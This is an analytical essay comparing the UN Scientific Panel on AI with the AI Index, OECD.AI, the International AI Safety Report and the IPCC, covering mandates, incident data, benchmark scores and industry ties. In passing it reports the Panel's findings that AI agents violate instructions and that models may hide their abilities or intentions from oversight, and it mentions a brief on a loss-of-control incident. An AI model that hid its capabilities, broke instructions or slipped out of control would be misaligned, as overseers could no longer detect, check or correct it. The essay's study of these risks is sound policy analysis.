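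The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) says its first report should not "be construed as representing the official views or positions of any Government", and its members affirm only broad agreement with the report. They describe it as a foundation for wider consultation with outside experts, whereas IPCC authors must complete their consultation before they publish.

| | Who commissions it | Who writes it | Who approves the text | How often | Is confidence stated? |
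|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Index | Stanford HAI | Staff, under a steering committee | No government | Yearly | No fixed scale |
| OECD.AI | OECD governments | OECD staff and expert groups | Government committees, for many papers | Continuously | No fixed scale |
| International AI Safety Report | Governments at the Bletchley summit | Independent experts | The chair has final responsibility | Yearly, with interim updates | In words, no fixed scale |
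| UN Panel | UN General Assembly | Its 40 members | The members | Yearly, plus briefs | In words, no fixed scale |
| IPCC | Member governments | Hundreds of selected scientists | Governments, line by line for the summary | Every five to eight years | Yes, on two fixed scales |

The OECD is closer to the IPCC on government approval than either of the two AI assessments is. Governments have asked for independent judgements of AI's risks without agreeing to endorse them.

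Pouget and colleagues warned that a purely scientific process at the UN might dilute the material on AI's risks and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. They added that if only one process were possible, a UN-led scientific report would probably be the most viable. Contrary to their recommendation, there are now two reports led by scientists, both chaired by Bengio (at the UN, jointly with the journalist Maria Ressa), and none that governments approve.

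A government mandate is useful even if governments don't approve the text. The UN Panel's co-chairs can brief the General Assembly up to twice a year, and they present each report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, so governments have to set aside time for the Panel's work. Stanford's editors have no standing invitation to do either. Approval would add most if governments then used the text as a basis for negotiations, but AI has no equivalent of the UN climate talks. That could change a little in 2027, when the Dialogue's co-chairs are due to hold consultations on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI.

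### Is the UN Panel distinct?

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI makes a broader claim for itself, describing other assessments as valuable but limited by "geographical mandate, sectoral perspective or lack of continuity". It names no examples, and the criticism fits some bodies much better than others.

The AI Index has published nine editions and OECD.AI has run since 2020, so "lack of continuity" doesn't describe either well. It better describes the International AI Safety Report, which began with a one-year mandate and depends on governments' continued support. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has published one preliminary report, and its next annual report is due for the Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the Panel's *Preliminary Report* page.

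The point about geography holds for the OECD, whose 38 members don't include China. The AI Index has no geographical mandate and is meant to cover the world, though an American university runs it and some of its data leaves out China. The UN Panel has members from every UN region, including two each from the United States and China.

The AI Index's chapters range from medicine to public opinion, so the criticism that coverage is limited to certain sectors doesn't apply to it. The Safety Report narrowed its scope in 2026 to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the UN Panel. The UN Panel is also limited by sector, since it excludes military AI, in which governments have a great deal at stake.

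The panel's better claim is that it is the only standing UN mechanism with a mandate to assess AI regularly. No tracker has a comparable mandate. But the panel's mandate is less secure than "standing" suggests. The resolution provides no new budget, and the panel's secretariat says the panel could not have done its work without contributions from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. The General Assembly may also decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference at its session beginning in September 2027, well before the first members' terms end.

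## What the evidence says on the points in dispute

The UN Panel's first report, published on 1 July 2026, relied on the trackers' data for many of its figures, so it allows a direct test of whether an assessment adds anything to the trackers.

### Data and judgement

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites the AI Index to show how concentrated AI development is. According to the Index, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models in 2025, against 35 in China and 13 in the rest of the world, and 91% of notable models came from the private sector. The three country counts add up to more than the Index's total of 102 because some models count for more than one country. The Panel doesn't mention this or explain what makes a model notable. The slip is small, but an expert assessment is supposed to catch such problems, and the Panel's 40 experts passed this one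 on unexamined.

The Panel also adapted three of its six figures from Epoch AI, including the charts of benchmark scores and AI companies' revenue. It used OECD evidence that a single provider holds 80% or more of the world market at several steps in the supply chain for advanced AI. It cited the OECD.AI Index on what a country needs to build and govern AI, and pointed readers to the OECD's incident monitor. Without the trackers, the Panel would have had to collect much of this information itself.

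Other statements in the report are the Panel's own judgements. The Panel finds "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, will not violate their instructions, and says that cases of violation are accumulating. It also judges current oversight inadequate for the risk of losing control of agents, partly because nobody can reliably detect a model that is hiding its abilities or intentions. A tracker could count the violations, but only someone who knows the research well can conclude that no known method rules them out.

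The Panel lists seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. They include whether productivity gains on single tasks add up to gains for a whole economy, how AI affects jobs, how much it helps non-state actors make biological weapons, and whether the existing instruments for governing AI work. A minister who has read one alarming study on any of these would benefit from knowing that 40 experts consider the question open.

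The Panel doesn't always follow its own advice, though. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to others, while Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found almost no effect in Danish data. The Panel takes this contrast as evidence that the same technology has different results under different national institutions. That may be right, but the American figure covers a narrow age group, so the gap could also come from differences in the workers studied. Thirty pages later, the Panel says that research allows no clear conclusion about the shape of AI's effects on jobs.

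The AI Index contains similar judgements. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes in its chapter on responsible AI that the standardised data needed to track fairness, privacy and explainability over time does not exist. It also finds no shared framework for weighing these aims against one another. Both findings would fit into the Panel's list of gaps.

Their treatment of those trade-offs shows what the Index lacks. A highlight at the front of the chapter states that techniques for improving one aspect of responsible AI "consistently degraded others". The chapter supports this with three studies:

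- Kemmerzell and Schreiner (2024) trained image classifiers on four sets of face pictures. Adding noise to protect privacy cut accuracy by up to 33 percentage points in some set-ups. But varying the training images to make the models more robust also made them more accurate and easier to explain, with only minor losses in privacy and fairness.
- Cecchini and colleagues (2024) compared 11 finished language models and found that none led on robustness, accuracy and avoiding toxic output at once. They were ranking models, so their result says little about what a training technique does.
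- Wasif and colleagues (2025) studied institutions that train a shared model without pooling their data. Privacy noise hurt the smaller institutions most, while encryption kept fairness more stable but needed two to three times the computing power.

The highlight overstates the evidence, which the editors describe as recent and limited to specific tasks. Under the IPCC's rules, they would have had to give the claim a confidence level, probably a low one, and outside reviewers could have objected on the record to the word "consistently".

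The chapter also has no finding on whether people can keep control of AI agents. Its closest evidence is a survey by the Index and McKinsey in which 62% of respondents named security and risk concerns as a main obstacle to using agents at full scale. The survey shows what businesses worry about, while the Panel's finding is about whether the worry is justified.

Supporters of an assessment have the better case on this point, but the Panel has not yet fully used the advantage an assessment offers. Its members affirm only broad agreement with the report, so a reader can't tell how many of the 40 agree with the sentence on guarantees or how sure they are. The fuller report due in 2027 will be a better test. If the Panel states its confidence and describes its disagreements there, it will offer something no tracker does. Otherwise, its advantage over the Index's editors will mostly be its wider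 membership and its mandate.

### Incident counts and what companies withhold

Both sides agree that important data is missing, and the number of AI incidents is one example. The AI Incident Database, an open archive launched in 2020, collects cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. Human editors check whether AI was involved enough in each submitted case to include it. Stanford HAI reports 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024, and warns that the totals change as editors add older cases. These checks make the records more reliable but slow additions, and coverage leans towards English-language media and well-publicised events.

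The OECD's monitor uses software to search news reports in many languages. The Index gives no yearly total for it, only a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026 and a six-month average of 326 a month. That makes about 1,950 incidents in half a year, more than five times as many as the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. Most of the gap must come from the difference in method, because the amount of harm from AI doesn't depend on who counts it.

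Neither total is a rate of harm, because neither database has a denominator, such as the number of people using AI or the number of tasks they give it. Incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 55% in 2025. Incidents per use would have fallen by about 22% if use of AI doubled that year, but risen by about 24% if use grew by a quarter. The counts also give every incident the same weight, though the Index's examples for 2025 include both a wave of fake websites imitating a bankrupt fabric retailer and antisemitic output from Grok, xAI's chatbot, that reached users across a whole social network. Both databases also depend on incidents being reported, so more journalists writing about AI would raise the numbers even if nothing else changed.

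A third measure, the Index's survey with McKinsey, shows a different trend. The share of organisations that said they had experienced an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those that had, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. This could mean that incidents are concentrating in fewer organisations, or only that these firms have become better at noticing them. The survey had no respondents in China.

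Developers hold much of the information that would help. The Index's editors looked for published results from seven leading models on nine benchmarks for safety and responsible AI, and could fill only five of the 63 cells in their table. A matching table for general capability has 36 cells filled. The editors say that companies do test for safety internally but seldom publish results that outsiders can compare. Some of the nine benchmarks are also several years old, so a developer may have moved on to better tests. But the broader trend is discouraging, with the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose, falling from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

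The UN Panel has no more power to make companies disclose test data than a tracker such as the AI Index. It writes that government experts mainly see the test data developers choose to share, and that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

Legislation could solve part of the problem. The EU will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, and researchers can then compare those reports with the counts from news coverage. If companies report many serious incidents that journalists missed, the present databases are missing a large share of the harm. Calculating incident rates also requires figures on how much people use AI, which will be harder to get. The Panel suggests using anonymised usage statistics, but developers have no common standard for producing them, and nobody can see how people use models they have downloaded and run themselves.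 A panel could still help by telling legislators which figures to demand.

### Humanity's Last Exam and the speed of publication

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions written to be hard for AI. In its July report, the Panel gave the top score as 45%, up from 8% sixteen months earlier. Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The 45% and 74.2% scores are not comparable, because Anthropic let its model use tools, while the Panel cites a public leaderboard run by the company Scale AI and doesn't say whether tools were allowed.

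*Humanity's Last Exam*, an online summary of Anthropic's results on the exam of that name, reports that tools raised the score of its Claude Mythos Preview model by about eight points. Without tools, the model had only its own reasoning. With them, it could search the web, fetch pages and run code. Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam and had another model check the transcripts for copied answers.

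| Date in 2026 | Model and tester | Score | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic | 56.8% | No |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic | 64.7% | Yes |
| June | Claude Fable 5, Artificial Analysis | 53% | Not stated |
| July | Top score in the UN Panel's report | 45% | Not stated |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic | 74.2% | Yes |

The fairest comparison is between the two scores with tools, which rose by 9.5 points in seven months. The table also shows that the Panel's figure was already out of date when it was published. In April, Anthropic had reported 56.8% without tools, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reported that Claude Fable 5 scored 53% in independent testing even though it refused 9% of the questions. The Panel knew about Mythos Preview, because it discusses the model's skill at finding software flaws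 at length. It seems to have taken the exam score from a leaderboard that didn't include the model.

Scores in a yearly tracker also go out of date quickly. The AI Index reports a gain of 30 percentage points on the exam in a single year, and Stanford HAI remarks that tests meant to stay hard for years now become too easy within months. The latest edition came out in April, and the next is presumably a year away. A database such as Epoch AI's, which staff update daily, is a better source for current scores. An assessment cannot keep up with daily updates and does not need to. The 45% figure is now out of date, but the Panel's judgement that a growing number of tests are too easy to tell strong models apart has gained support since July.

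The Panel's thematic briefs are faster than its yearly reports. It released the first on 21 September, about an AI incident from that summer, according to the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Its 40 experts, from every region, produced a joint assessment within a few months of the incident and released an unedited version in time for the yearly gathering of world leaders at the General Assembly. They could not have met this timetable if governments had needed to approve the text line by line.

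The common objection that an IPCC for AI would be too slow is sound if governments must approve its reports, but weak if the panel has a mandate and doesn't need that approval. The evidence for this is only one brief, though. If a second and third were produced as quickly, and their edited versions contained few corrections, that would largely settle the argument.

### Industry ties

Both the AI Index and the UN Panel have ties to the industry they report on. Google and OpenAI support the Index, and Oweke of the Council on Foreign Relations counts four Panel members at large American technology firms. Jian Wang, one of the Panel's two Chinese members, founded Alibaba Cloud (Fudan University, 2026). Silvio Savarese, a Salesforce scientist on the Panel, now co-chairs the Index's steering committee, so he helps oversee one of the Panel's main sources of data.

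The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* describes the Panel's members as "independent of any government, institution or company". They serve in a personal capacity, but some still draw a company salary. The Panel's report lists members by country, not employer, so readers have to look up any company ties themselves. Adding employers would be easy and would build more trust than another statement of independence.

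None of this shows that a company has changed a finding. Both bodies criticize the industry despite their contacts in it. Stanford HAI writes that the most capable models are now among the least transparent, and the Panel complains that companies largely design the safety tests for their own products. This is mild evidence of independence, since criticism of a whole industry does little harm to any one firm. A finding against a named sponsor or employer would be stronger evidence.

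### Do governments use any of it?

The clearest case of influence is the OECD's definition of an AI system. Salvaggio traces it through four texts:

| Text | Characteristic wording | Where people appear |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "for a given set of human-defined objectives" | They set the objectives and design the system |
| OECD, 2023 | "for explicit or implicit objectives" | Not mentioned |
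| EU AI Act, 2024 | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | They design the system |
| UN Panel, 2026 | "perceive, learn and act" | Not mentioned |

The EU's legislators adopted most of the OECD's 2023 definition, including the phrase about explicit or implicit objectives, so an OECD text now helps determine which products a binding law covers. The Panel changed the definition more, keeping the idea that systems infer from inputs how to generate outputs but adding "actions" to the list of outputs and removing the reference to objectives.

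Salvaggio complains that the wording of the Panel's definition hides AI's makers. He also objects to the word "experience" for training data, which he thinks makes software sound like a person. He expects policymakers who start from this wording to overlook the developers' responsibility. He is right about the wording, and he points out that it fits badly with the Panel's own statement that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm. But that statement also weakens his prediction, because policymakers who read past the definition will find plenty about who is responsible. The Panel says elsewhere that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release, and that AI's power to persuade is "engineered, not inevitable".

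The definition's success offers some support to those who want government approval. The OECD publishes much data on AI, but its clearest influence on law comes from a text that its member governments formally adopted. That support is limited because a definition isn't an assessment of evidence. The OECD's AI Principles, which contain the definition, also seem to affect companies less directly. In the Index's survey, the share of organisations that named them as an influence on their responsible-AI decisions fell from 21% in 2024 to 16% in 2025, while 43% named the EU AI Act. The 2025 survey added two options, both technical standards, which may have drawn some answers away from the Principles.

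There is little evidence that governments act on the reports themselves. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the July meeting of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, to which the UN invited all 193 member states, as "informed by" the UN Panel's first report. This shows that the report was on the agenda, but not that it changed any delegation's position. The best-documented official use of the AI Index is by the Panel, which is not a government.

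Someone could settle the question with fairly little effort by searching bills, regulators' impact assessments and negotiating texts for references to each report, then checking whether the cited finding affected the decision. The Dialogue's 2027 meeting, which the Panel's next report is meant to inform, would be a good place to start.
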